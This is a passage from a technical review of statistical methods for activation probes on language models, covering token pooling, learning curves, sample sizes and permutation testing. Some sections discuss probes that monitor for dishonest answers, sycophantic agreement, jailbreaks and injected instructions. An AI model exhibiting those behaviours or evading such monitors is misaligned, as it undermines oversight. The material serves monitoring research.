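| Average of token scores | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Classifier trained on averaged activations | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Asking the model directly | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Highest token score | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The highest token score came first in 47 of the 48 combinations of dataset, model and method of finding the direction. Its largest improvement over the best alternative was 14 points, on COCO, a set of everyday photographs.

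Taking the maximum could have worked best even if all the tokens expressing a concept had scored well above the rest, so Goldberg and colleagues varied the threshold to find out how concentrated the evidence was. Detection was usually best when only the top 5–10% of the tokens expressing a concept exceeded it. Lower thresholds caught more of these tokens but also let in too many unrelated ones. A fixed cut-off at the top 10% worked almost as well as a tuned threshold on most datasets, though on the essays its F1 was 0.52, compared with 0.55 for a classifier trained on averaged activations.

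The study explains the tail by the way attention works. Attention heads let each token take in information from others. Consider a head that reads and writes along the concept's direction, and let sᵢ be the score of token i. One pass through the head gives

new sᵢ = sᵢ + λ Σⱼ aᵢⱼsⱼ, with aᵢⱼ proportional to exp(γsᵢsⱼ)

Here aᵢⱼ is how much token i attends to token j, and λ and γ are positive constants. Tokens with high scores attend mostly to other high-scoring tokens, so they receive larger additions and the gaps between scores grow. If the scores already have a longer tail at the high end, the gaps there grow fastest. After many passes, the high-scoring tokens all attend to the same top token and their relative differences shrink, so the theory predicts a distinct tail only over a limited number of layers.

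Goldberg and colleagues found heads of this kind for every concept in every model they tested. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, removing these heads narrowed the gap between the highest-scoring tokens and typical tokens more than removing random heads did. The theory doesn't explain where the initial tail comes from.

Sarcasm was the main exception. On an additional dataset of sarcastic tweets, the highest token score ranked first in only one of eight combinations. The researchers suspect this is a side effect of how they generated the data. GPT-4o wrote the sarcastic and sincere passages from different instructions, so the passages may differ in style throughout, which an average over all tokens would pick up.

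The study provides little evidence about how many examples a detection study needs, because it used labels for individual tokens and, for most datasets, excluded concepts with fewer than 100 to 300 samples. As in the case where five extreme examples are enough, the researcher already has a good direction before looking for extreme scores.

### When the maximum does worse

Other experiments have found that maximum pooling performs worse, and much of the disagreement seems to come from how they learned the direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions for concepts such as sentiment and truthfulness on last-token activations. Using the highest token score lowered the AUC in all six combinations of concept and model, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. A direction that separates final tokens may give misleading scores on other tokens, and taking the maximum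 then selects the most misleading one. The paper warns that this result is not evidence against directions fitted on all tokens.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested whether probes that detect false answers from language models should apply a small neural network before or after taking the maximum over tokens. When the probes took the maximum of each coordinate first, maximum pooling did worse than mean pooling in nine of twelve settings. When they applied the network to each token first, maximum pooling did better than mean pooling in all twelve. In one setting with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this change raised the AUC of maximum pooling from 0.880 to 0.937, while mean pooling stayed at about 0.91. When the maximum is taken first, each coordinate can come from a different token, so the combined vector may not resemble any activation the model computed.

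The best rule also varies between concepts and datasets. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance topics in text and found that the last token worked best for environmental content and maximum pooling for the other two. EleutherAI found that mean pooling generally worked better than the last token on one collection of datasets, but the last token generally worked better on datasets from Gurnee and colleagues.

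Learning the weights from data avoids having to choose a rule, but as with other flexible probes, the extra weights can fit noise when labelled passages are scarce. EleutherAI's attention probes with eight sets of weights mostly beat mean pooling on the first collection. On the datasets from Gurnee and colleagues, they were not clearly better than the last token, even though an attention probe can imitate a last-token probe exactly. With a direction learned from separate token-level data, an alternative with no extra weights to fit is to test both the mean and the maximum token score, each at the 2.5% level, as with dense and sparse signals across coordinates.

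## How many examples probes have needed in practice

The sample-size formulas so far require a separation, a purity or a number of affected coordinates, which researchers rarely know before they have data. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to work out, without these quantities, how many examples it takes to compare two probes, such as one trained on BERT's activations and one trained on another model's. Probing datasets then ranged from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000, and there was no standard way to choose a size.

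### A worst-case bound and a pilot study

They started from a *generalization bound*, which limits how much less accurate the classifier that best fits the training data can be than the best classifier available. With M possible classifiers and n training examples, the difference is at most

√(2 log(2M/δ) / n)

except with a probability of δ, which they set to 10⁻⁸. Each weight of a probe takes up 32 bits and so has 2³² possible values, and they put the number of possible probes at 2³² × (d + 1). For d = 4,096 and a difference of at most 5 percentage points, this gives about 40,000 training examples.

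However, this count of possible probes is wrong. All 4,097 weights can vary independently, so there are (2³²)^4,097 possible probes, and the bound becomes about 73 million examples. Therefore, 40,000 examples are not guaranteed to be enough. The corrected bound is too loose to use because it has to hold for any relationship between activations and labels.

To get a recommendation for a particular comparison, Zhu and colleagues ran a small pilot study, took half the difference between the two probes' accuracies as the allowed error and solved the bound for n. They then checked whether datasets of various sizes had enough power, using *McNemar's test*. Both probes classify the same test examples, so only the examples that exactly one of them gets right can reveal a difference. If the first probe alone is right on b examples and the second alone on c, the statistic is

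(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a 5% test rejects when it exceeds 3.84. Suppose there are 1,000 test examples, with b = 60 and c = 40. The accuracies differ by two percentage points and the statistic is 4.0, which is significant. With b = 150 and c = 130, the difference is still two points, but the statistic is only 1.4. (The paper prints the formula with proportions, so readers have to multiply it by the number of test examples.) To estimate power, the researchers repeatedly drew part of the test data and counted how often the result was significant.

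| Comparison | Accuracy gap in the pilots | Test examples that gave 80% power | Training examples at that size | Recommended training examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT and a damaged BERT, finding swapped words | 9–15 points | 256 | 1,024 | 17,000–50,000 |
| BERT and GloVe word vectors, finding the tense | 1–5 points | 4,096 | 16,384 | 158,000–4.6 million |
| Linear probe and small neural network, finding swapped words | 1–2 points | More than 16,384 | More than 65,536 | 800,000–7.8 million |

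In the first two comparisons, the recommended sample sizes were about 10 to 280 times the size that turned out to be enough. They were also unstable, because the recommended size grows with the inverse square of the pilot's accuracy gap. The recommendation of 4.6 million came from a pilot in which the gap happened to be 0.9 points. In the third comparison, Zhu and colleagues concluded that the two probes did not really differ, but an underpowered test can't establish that. Their simulation of power from pilot data is more useful than the bound, because the simulation depends on how often the two probes actually disagree.

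### From 32 labels to a million

More recent studies have measured *learning curves*, which show how performance improves with data, and the results vary widely. The curves rise quickly for probes that predict whether a model needs to call an external tool, such as a search engine. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.81 to 0.89 across six models with 90 labelled examples, and 0.89 to 0.96 with 900.

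The largest set of curves comes from Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They trained probes with 32 to a million labels on 20 base models, which are language models without any later training as assistants. Their main probe scores every token using the activations of all layers, smooths the scores and takes the highest. They describe its error, 1 − AUC, with a simple law. The error starts at 0.5 and falls towards a floor that depends on the model. With D labels and a model of N billion parameters, the fraction of that distance still to cover is

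B / (B + D√N)

where B is a constant for each task and model family. The probe is halfway to its floor at B/√N labels. The table applies this to Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task | B | Labels to get halfway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful instruction hidden in data that an agent reads | 111 | 40 |
| Harmful request | 112 | 40 |
| Assistant agrees with a user's false claim | 1,326 | 480 |
| Harmful request inside a jailbreak prompt | 2,135 | 770 |
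| Content violates a given policy clause | 2,388 | 870 |
| False statement | 3,427 | 1,240 |

The law is approximate, and its predictions for these tasks differ from the measured errors by 0.025 to 0.045 on average, which is far too little to explain the differences between tasks. The harmful requests in the table are largely the same ones in three settings. Putting them in emails, web pages or tool outputs hardly changed the number of labels needed, while putting them in jailbreak prompts raised it about 19-fold. One in five of the jailbreak examples also disguised the request, for instance with a cipher, which probably accounts for some of the increase.

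Some probes in other work needed few examples because their datasets were easy. Wu and Wei tried a classifier that uses only which words and word pairs occur in a text, and it reached an AUC of at least 0.70 on all 14 publicly available safety datasets where they could test it. On half of those datasets, their probe reached 0.90 with 32 labels. To remove these word cues, they built their own datasets from *minimal pairs*, two texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, one pair consists of a true statement about the army in which someone served and the same statement with that army replaced by the Marine Corps.

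Larger models needed fewer labels. In the Qwen2.5 family, the number needed to get halfway on false statements fell from 8,200 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 240 for the 72-billion-parameter model. Based on the number of dimensions, we would expect the opposite, because the probe for the largest model has about 30 times as many weights as the probe for the smallest. The signal must therefore get stronger with model size, or lie more in directions that a probe learns easily. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) found a similar but less regular trend for spam detection in Qwen3 models.

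The type of probe also matters. Wu and Wei compared their probe with a logistic regression on the last token's activation at one layer. For false statements in Qwen2.5-32B, the logistic regression was better until there were about 9,100 labels, after which their larger probe was better. The law, fitted only to the smaller models in the family, predicted that this crossover would happen at 9,300 labels.

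Adding a question to the prompt can also reduce the amount of data a probe needs. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, added a question after each passage, such as whether it contains violence, and trained a probe on the activation at the end of this longer prompt. They tested GPT-4o on harassment, violence, false answers and the sentiment of film reviews. This method did better than an ordinary last-token probe, especially when there were few labelled examples. However, the model may work out the answer only because of the question, so a successful probe doesn't show that the activations carry the concept during normal use. Tillman and Mossing also got better results from probes on SAE features than from ordinary probes, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues found no meaningful average gain at any training size.

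### Why some concepts need more examples

To find out why such differences arise, Checkervarty (2026) kept the method fixed and varied the concept in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*. The three concepts were whether a situation is high-stakes, whether an assistant's reply could harm someone and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The test data had 6,462 conversations from 14 distributions, four each for the first two concepts and six for instruction following. The four high-stakes distributions were chatbot conversations, medical records, doctor–patient dialogues and an agent's tool calls.

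Four language models wrote the training conversations. They received either a general prompt, with a definition of the concept and one example, or a detailed prompt that also described the kinds of conversation in the test data. The probe computed a weighted average of token scores from layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B-IT. Checkervarty trained it on up to eight random draws at each of seven training sizes between 10 and 590 examples. The table shows AUCs and saturation points for detailed prompts, with the AUCs averaged over the four generating models.

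| Concept | AUC, 10 examples | AUC, 80 examples | AUC, 590 examples | Saturation point | Median half-gain size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-stakes situation | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 110–170 | 22 |
| Harmful reply | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 110–350 | 22 |
| Instruction followed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 350 to over 590 | 164 |

The *saturation point* is the training size after which no further doubling raises the AUC by more than 0.01. The *half-gain size*, estimated from a fitted curve, is the number of examples at which the probe has made half its eventual improvement. A probe can have a small half-gain size without ending up good. On one distribution of harmful replies, probes trained with general prompts had half-gain sizes of 10 to 19 but levelled off at AUCs between 0.72 and 0.81.

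The order of the concepts was similar on three smaller models, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, although probes on the smallest never learned to detect instruction following. More than half of the curves on these models were still rising at 590 examples. Across all four models, the test distribution explained 42–45% of the variation in log half-gain size, and the concept accounted for most of that. The choice of probed model, generating model and prompt together explained less than 10%. However, individual half-gain sizes are very uncertain. For a third of the curves that rose at all, the 95% interval spanned more than a factor of ten.

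Instruction following might need more data because each kind of failure is hard to recognise, or because the kinds have little in common. For instance, a reply can refuse a harmless question, contradict a document or repeat the answer to an earlier question. Checkervarty separated these two explanations with a *coverage test*, which compares three training sets for each test distribution: only examples of the same kind, the full mixture of kinds, and the mixture without that kind. Checkervarty ran the test both on generated examples and on real ones from the same sources as the test data.

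| Concept | Training examples | Half-gain size, same kind only | Half-gain size, full mixture | Share of the gain kept without that kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-stakes situation | Generated | 7 | 8 | 95% |
| High-stakes situation | Real | 12 | 16 | 95% |
| Harmful reply | Generated | 7 | 18 | 90% |
| Harmful reply | Real | 9 | 20 | 76% |
| Instruction followed | Generated | 11 | 117 | 67% |
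| Instruction followed | Real | 17 | 75 | 51% |

All figures are medians. Probes learned instruction following almost as quickly as the other concepts when they had examples of the right kind, and much more slowly only when they had the mixture. If six kinds are equally common and examples of one don't help with another, a probe needs six times as many examples from the mixture as of the right kind. The ratio was about five for instruction following and close to one for high-stakes situations, where an example of any kind was nearly as useful as one of the right kind. Checkervarty estimates that coverage accounts for 79% of the gap between instruction following and the other concepts on generated examples, and 66% on real ones.

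Similarly, a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, which Checkervarty cites, found that truthfulness probes did as well with 10 examples per dataset as with 800, while adding datasets continued to help. Coverage may also be one reason detecting false statements took so many labels in Wu and Wei's experiments. Their training and test statements covered different relations, so a probe might be trained on claims about birthplaces and tested on claims about political parties.

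Checkervarty also proposes a rule for planning. If T is the AUC of probes trained on one kind of example and tested on the others, a mixture of K kinds should require about 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T) times as many examples as a single kind. For real examples of instruction following, K = 6 and T = 0.59, so the factor is 5.1. A single kind needs 17 examples, so the rule gives 87 for the mixture, compared with a measured 75. The rule was within a factor of two on 12 of 14 distributions with real examples but only 8 of 13 with generated ones, so it is a rough guide. The evidence for coverage as a general explanation is still limited, because it comes from only three concepts, one of which differs from the other two.

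### Synthetic examples and rare positives

Training on generated examples can also limit a probe's performance, however many are used. In the coverage test, probes trained on real examples of the right kind reached an AUC of at least 0.99 on every distribution, while those trained on generated examples of the right kind levelled off at median AUCs of 0.84 to 0.96, depending on the concept. Improving the prompts helped more than generating more examples. With 590 generated examples, the average AUC for instruction following was 0.71 with general prompts and 0.84 with detailed ones. For six distributions, Checkervarty had a language model read real examples and write five prompts, and the choice of prompt changed the final AUC by up to 0.23. A learning curve on synthetic data can therefore flatten because the generating model captures the concept poorly, even when the probed model represents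 it clearly.

Someone monitoring a model for rare misbehaviour may have thousands of ordinary conversations but only a few confirmed incidents to use as positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied this imbalance using spam emails in Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained probes either on equal numbers of positives and negatives or on the same positives with many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). The table gives the average change for the five best probes from adding the extra negatives. Recall is the share of positives that a probe flags when it also flags 1% of negatives.

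| Test data | Training positives | Change in AUC | Change in recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

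A gain of this size with few positives is about what theory predicts. The noise in the estimated difference between class means has a squared length of about d(1/n₊ + 1/n₋). With five positives, going from five negatives to 1,750 halves this squared length, as doubling both classes would. Adding more negatives can never reduce it by more than half, as with the variance formula for test sets. If s = 5 and d = 4,096, the expected AUC rises from 0.67 to 0.73. The extra negatives gave no clear benefit on text messages, perhaps because the probe learned more from them about ordinary emails than about spam in general.

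Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write additional spam emails based on 1 to 10 real ones. For the five best probes, adding one generated email per real one worked best. It raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, roughly as much as doubling the number of real positives. Using generated emails to increase the number of positives 10-fold or 20-fold made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real emails. Some of the generated emails were very similar, so the probes may have learned the generator's style.

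Rare misbehaviour is probably harder to find than these results suggest. Spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, and the researchers kept only emails that Gemma itself classified correctly. For dishonesty, they used only questions that the model answered correctly when not pressured to lie.

### Learning curves are not power curves

A learning curve shows how well a probe ranks new examples after training on a given number of labels. Power also depends on how many held-out examples the researcher uses to test the probe.

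The table illustrates this with Wu and Wei's fitted law for false statements in Qwen2.5-7B. It uses the AUC from that law in the earlier formula for the number of held-out examples, at a 5% significance level and 80% power, assuming independent test examples.

| Training labels | Expected AUC | Held-out examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.53 | 2,270 |
| 300 | 0.58 | 330 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 63 |
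| 10,000 | 0.86 | Fewer than 20 |

The smallest total is about 600 labelled examples, with somewhat more than half used for training. Getting within 0.01 of the best AUC takes about 49,000 training labels. The exact figures are uncertain because the law's AUC is typically off by 0.03, which considerably changes the number of held-out examples needed when the AUC is close to 0.5. But as in theory, detection takes far less data than training the best possible probe. Wu and Wei had 36,000 test examples, enough to detect an AUC of about 0.508 with 80% power, so a point that looks like chance on their graphs could be strong evidence of a signal.

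The half-gain size can be larger than the number of training examples needed to detect a concept. With 10 training examples, fewer than half the half-gain size, Checkervarty's high-stakes probes already had an average AUC of 0.80, and about 20 held-out examples would be enough to distinguish that from chance. After a curve flattens, more test examples still increase power, even though more training examples no longer improve the probe. The curves average over several random training sets, so a researcher with a single small dataset may get a much better or worse probe than the curves show.

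Power also varies between kinds of the same concept. When Checkervarty wrote a short prompt for each distribution, the probe for unjustified refusals reached its final performance with 60 examples. The probes for replies that answer an earlier question instead of the latest one were at chance with 30 examples and still improving at 540.

Training on the wrong kind of example can also make a signal harder to detect. A probe trained on real examples of unjustified refusals had an AUC of only about 0.56 on the other failures to follow instructions. Distinguishing that from chance would take more than 500 held-out examples. A probe trained on the right kind of example could reach an AUC of 0.99 or more.

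A combined score can hide such differences. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of six kinds of example. A probe separates the first kind perfectly but gives the other five random scores that fall between the first kind's positives and negatives. By the purity law, its AUC on the whole set is 0.65. That is easy to detect with 100 examples, but it looks like a weak signal for the whole concept when it is a strong signal for one kind. Reporting the AUC for each kind avoids this mistake, but each kind then needs enough test examples. Detecting an AUC of 0.60 separately in all six takes about 206 examples per kind, or more than 1,200 in total.

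## Keeping false positives at the stated rate

The sample sizes so far assume that a test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time when the activations carry no signal. This holds when a researcher scores a probe trained on other data once on independent examples. But most probing studies reuse examples through cross-validation, average over random seeds, take many tokens from each text or compare many layers, and each of these can raise the real false positive rate well above 5%.

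### Chance results in small samples

Neuroscientists ran into this problem first, because brain recordings are expensive and samples are small. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, generated 100 datasets of Gaussian noise, split each into two arbitrary classes and trained standard classifiers on 24 to 500 examples. With fewer than 100 examples, cross-validated accuracy sometimes reached 70%. Real brain recordings from the seconds before a stimulus, which can't contain information about it, also gave accuracies far from 50%. Changing the cross-validation didn't solve the problem, because it adds no new data. Using ten folds instead of five made practically no difference, repeating the cross-validation up to 20 times hardly reduced the spread of accuracies, and leaving out one example at a time increased it.

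Combrisson and Jerbi recommend comparing accuracy with a binomial threshold instead of 50%, as in the earlier example that required 59 correct answers out of 100. This threshold assumes that every test example is an independent trial, which isn't true under cross-validation. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured the difference on simulated data that a linear classifier labels with 75% accuracy. With 100 independent trials, 90% of accuracy estimates would fall within about 7 points of the true accuracy, compared with about 10 points for cross-validation on 100 examples. Varoquaux's rule of thumb for this margin is 15 points for 30 examples, 6 for 300 and 3 for 1,000. Half of the 642 brain-imaging studies in the paper had 89 samples or fewer.

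### How cross-validation widens the null distribution

Cross-validated results vary so much because the folds' results are correlated, as an example with two folds shows. Suppose the activations carry no signal, and a researcher splits them into halves A and B. The probe's weights are the difference between the class means in the half used for training, δ̂ₐ or δ̂ᵦ. The gap between the two classes' average scores is δ̂ᵦ·δ̂ₐ when the probe trained on B is tested on A, and δ̂ₐ·δ̂ᵦ, the same number, when the probe trained on A is tested on B. If one fold gives a good result by luck, so does the other, and averaging them removes almost none of the noise. In high dimensions, the spread of the result is about √2 ≈ 1.41 times that of a fixed probe tested on all the examples.

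Hai and Li measured this effect for logistic regression in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* They ran their whole detection procedure, with five folds and five random seeds, on features that were pure noise, usually 1,000 times per setting. The spread of the AUC was 1.17 to 1.31 times σ₀, the value for a fixed probe. They compared three versions of the test, all at a stated level of 5%:

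| Spread assumed under the null hypothesis | AUC needed with 300 examples | Actual false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| σ₀/√5, treating the five seeds as independent | 0.525 | 22–37% |
| σ₀ | 0.555 | 6.7–11.0% |
| 1.4σ₀ | 0.577 | 1.7–4.1% |

The five seeds only split the same examples differently, so dividing by √5 counts the same evidence five times. The 37% figure comes from a setting that drew 1,000 sentences from a pool of 680, so it contained duplicates. Without that setting, the highest rate in the first row is 32%. The other two rows already exclude it. With duplicates, even the widened null gave 12% false positives.

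Hai and Li chose the factor of 1.4 to cover the largest inflation they had measured without duplicates, so their test is a little too strict. If the real inflation is 1.25, the test needs about 17% more examples than one with exactly the right threshold. The factor may not suit a different probe or number of folds, but anyone can repeat the calibration on noise. Estimating the error from the spread across folds can't replace this calibration, because in Varoquaux's simulations, error bars calculated that way were at most 70% as wide as they should have been.

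When a significance test treats repeated runs on the same dataset as independent, adding runs produces more false positives. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested whether activations separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. For a typical dataset of 2,000 sentences, they trained a probe on a random 1,600 and tested it on the other 400, and repeated this 100 times. They used a t-test to compare the accuracies with those of probes trained on shuffled labels. The t-test treats the runs as independent, so its standard error keeps shrinking as runs are added, though the dataset stays the same. By a rough calculation, an average difference of 0.6 percentage points would count as significant before any correction for multiple tests, even though the accuracy of a fixed probe on 2,000 independent sentences has a standard error of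 1.1 points.

Li and Kim also required a difference of at least five points. They chose this margin after finding that differences ranged from −2.6 to +1.7 points at the word just before the grammatical error, where there is nothing to detect. The margin probably does more than the t-test to prevent false positives. It also means they would count a real difference of three points as a failure.

### Permutation tests

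A permutation test avoids having to calculate the spread, because it measures what the researcher's own procedure produces by chance. It works as follows:

1. Run the complete analysis on the real labels and record a single result, such as the cross-validated AUC averaged over all seeds.
2. Shuffle the labels among the independent units. If every conversation has one label, this means shuffling labels between whole conversations, not between tokens.
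3. Repeat every step that used the labels, including any choice of neurons, penalty or layer, and record the new result.
4. Carry out steps 2 and 3 B times, and count the number b of shuffles that did at least as well as the real labels.
5. Calculate p = (1 + b)/(1 + B), and reject the null hypothesis if p is no larger than the level.

*Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes this kind of test as a way to check whether a classifier has found a real class structure in the data. The test remains valid for scores averaged over seeds or splits, because the scores in each shuffle's average depend on each other in the same way.

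Step 3 matters most when the analysis selects something. Suppose a researcher has 100 examples of pure noise in 4,096 coordinates, uses all the labels to pick the 100 coordinates that differ most between the classes, then cross-validates a probe on them. The probe's accuracy will be above 95% because the selection used the test examples' labels. If the researcher shuffles the labels only after selecting the coordinates, accuracy on the shuffled labels stays near 50% and the test rejects the null hypothesis almost every time. Repeating the selection for each shuffle inflates the shuffled accuracies as much as the real one, which corrects the false positive rate.

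Ali and Olivetti compared permutation tests with binomial tests of cross-validated accuracy on simulated data. The binomial test missed fewer real differences but gave more false positives than its stated level allowed, so at least part of its apparent advantage came from a threshold that was too low.

### Why a permutation p-value is never zero

Many programs calculate the p-value as b/B, the fraction of shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that this produces too many false positives. Without a signal, the real labels are just another shuffle, so b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to B. The chance that b/B is at most α is therefore (⌊Bα⌋ + 1)/(B + 1), where ⌊Bα⌋ is Bα rounded down. At a stated 5% level, the false positive rate is 9.5% with 20 shuffles and 5.9% with 100. Calculating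 the p-value as (b + 1)/(B + 1) corrects the error.

With 1,000 shuffles and one test, the difference is negligible, but it becomes serious when a researcher runs many tests. Llama-3-8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 coordinates across its layers. If none carried a signal and each were tested with 1,000 shuffles, about 131 would score higher than every one of their shuffles by chance. The formula b/B gives all of them a p-value of zero, which remains significant under any correction for multiple tests.

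*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that (1 + b)/(1 + B) is exact only when the shuffles all differ from one another and from the original labelling. Most software draws shuffles independently, so some may repeat. The formula then gives a slightly too large p-value, which is harmless except in very small samples.

With B shuffles, the smallest p-value the test can return is 1/(B + 1), so a 5% level needs at least 19 shuffles and a 0.1% level needs at least 999. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) used 200 shuffles to test whether five models' representations of 636 sentences reflected a scale from despair to serenity. All ten p-values were 1/201, or 0.00498, because no shuffle did as well as the real labels. The p-values therefore can't be used to rank the models, whose probes explained between 63% and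 79% of the variance in the scores. For one model, Zhao had picked layer 24 in an earlier sweep that used the labels, and the shuffles kept that layer fixed. This hardly matters for an effect this strong, but if the effect were weak, each shuffle would need to repeat the sweep.

The number of possible labellings also limits how small the p-value can be. With three positive and three negative conversations, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so p can't be below 0.05 however many shuffles the researcher draws.

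### When shuffling gives the wrong null distribution

A permutation test is valid only if every shuffled labelling would be as likely as the real one when there is no signal. Statisticians call this condition *exchangeability*, and researchers often build datasets in ways that violate it.

In a dataset of minimal pairs, each pair contains one positive and one negative example. Shuffling all the labels freely produces pairs with two positives or two negatives, which cannot occur in the real dataset. The researcher should instead swap the two labels within each pair at random. With m pairs there are 2^m possible labellings, so reaching the 5% level takes at least five pairs.

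Labels may also depend on where a text came from. If most positives are news articles and most negatives are stories, shuffling labels across all texts removes the link between source and label, and the test can reject the null hypothesis merely because activations differ between news and fiction. Shuffling labels only within each source preserves that link, but it can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

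Shuffling the labels tests whether labels and activations are independent, which is a stronger condition than equal means. If one class is more variable than the other and the classes differ in size, a permutation test of the means can reject more than 5% of the time even when the means are equal. Making the classes the same size largely avoids this problem.

### Many tokens from the same conversation

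Suppose 25 positive and 25 negative conversations each provide 20 tokens, for a total of 1,000. Tokens from the same conversation share a topic and a style, so their probe scores are correlated. If the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the average of m scores has a variance of (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m times that of a single score. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent tokens that would give the same precision:

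n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With n = 1,000, m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000/10.5, or about 95. A test that treats the 1,000 tokens as independent underestimates the spread by a factor of √10.5 ≈ 3.2, so its false positive rate is about 31% at a stated level of 5%. The smallest AUC the study can detect with 80% power is about 0.65, compared with 0.55 if the 1,000 tokens were independent.

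Taking more tokens from each conversation adds little. At a correlation of 0.5, 50 conversations are equivalent to at most 100 independent tokens. Spreading the same 1,000 tokens over 100 conversations raises the effective sample size to 182. The formula assumes that all tokens in a conversation have the same label. If the label changes within conversations, comparing tokens from the same conversation cancels much of what they share, so less of the effective sample size is lost.

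These figures are for a fixed probe. Cross-validation can inflate the false positive rate more if tokens from one conversation are in both the training and the test folds. The probe can then learn to recognise each conversation and reproduce its label, so it can score far above chance without any signal for the concept. Varoquaux warns of the same problem when several scans of one person are split between training and test sets. Shuffling the labels of individual tokens doesn't reveal this problem, because tokens from the same conversation then no longer share a label for the probe to reproduce.

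Researchers should therefore keep each conversation in a single fold and shuffle labels by conversation. Averaging the token scores within each conversation and analysing the 50 averages is often simpler. In the example this loses no information, since the 50 averages are as informative as 95 independent tokens. The independent unit can also be larger than a conversation. Ten paraphrases of one sentence form one unit, as do passages a language model wrote from the same template.

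### Searching over layers and methods

A researcher who tests all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B at the 5% level has an 81% chance of at least one false positive if the results are independent. The results are correlated, because each layer builds on the output of the one before, so the chance is lower but still well above 5%. Trying several token positions, pooling rules and types of probe multiplies the number of tests.

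Varoquaux tried almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, voxel selection and smoothing on brain scans of a person looking at faces and places. Swapping the two labels in every other scanning session made the true accuracy 50%. With all 12 sessions, the measured accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%. With six sessions the best combination reached 57%, and with four it reached 71%. Someone who reported only the best combination could have claimed a clear result from data with no usable signal. This kind of selection may partly explain why studies with small samples reported higher accuracies than studies with large ones in most of the research areas Varoquaux reviewed.

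The simplest remedy is to choose the layer, position and probe on one part of the data and test only that choice on the rest. The test needs no correction as long as the researcher doesn't choose again after seeing the result. However, this leaves less data for the test, and the chosen layer may not be the best one.

If every layer has to be tested, the *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated. The next table shows how much more data this requires for the AUC test with a fixed probe and 80% power.

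| Number of tests | Level for each test | Smallest detectable AUC, 300 examples | Examples needed for an AUC of 0.60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 206 |
| 32 (layers) | 0.0016 | 0.63 | 480 |
| 192 (32 layers, 3 positions, 2 probes) | 0.00026 | 0.64 | 620 |
| 131,072 (all coordinates) | 0.0000004 | 0.69 | 1,120 |

Going from one test to 32 more than doubles the required sample, but going from 32 to 192 adds only 29%. A researcher who already has to correct for all layers can therefore add a few positions or probes with a small increase in sample size. Permutation tests also need more shuffles as the number of tests grows. With 32 tests, the smallest possible p-value must be at most 0.05/32, which takes at least 639 shuffles, so Zhao's 200 would not be enough.

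The Bonferroni correction works only if the individual p-values are right. When Hai and Li ran families of 24 tests on noise without widening the null distribution or correcting for the number of tests, 83% to 95% of the families contained at least one false positive. With both corrections, at most 3% did.

The correction is stricter than necessary when tests are highly correlated. The *maximum statistic* accounts for this correlation. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same shuffled labels at every layer and records only the highest AUC. A layer is significant if its real AUC exceeds 95% of these maxima. If 32 layers were correlated enough that their maximum behaved like that of five independent tests, detecting an AUC of 0.60 would take about 330 examples instead of 480. *Spatial frequency supports the emergence of categorical representations in visual cortex* uses this method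 to correct for decoding brain activity at many points in time, with 1,000 shuffles per participant. The method works best when all the tests have similar null distributions. If one token position has fewer examples than another, its AUC varies more and will supply most of the maxima, so the researcher should first divide each result by the spread of its null distribution.

Both methods limit the chance of even one false positive. *False discovery rate* control instead limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The usual Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most 0.05i/m. It then counts the tests with the i smallest p-values as significant. If 16 of 32 layers have p-values of 0.025 or less, all 16 are significant, whereas Bonferroni would require each p-value to be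 below 0.0016. The procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and for common kinds of positive correlation, and results from neighbouring layers are usually positively correlated.

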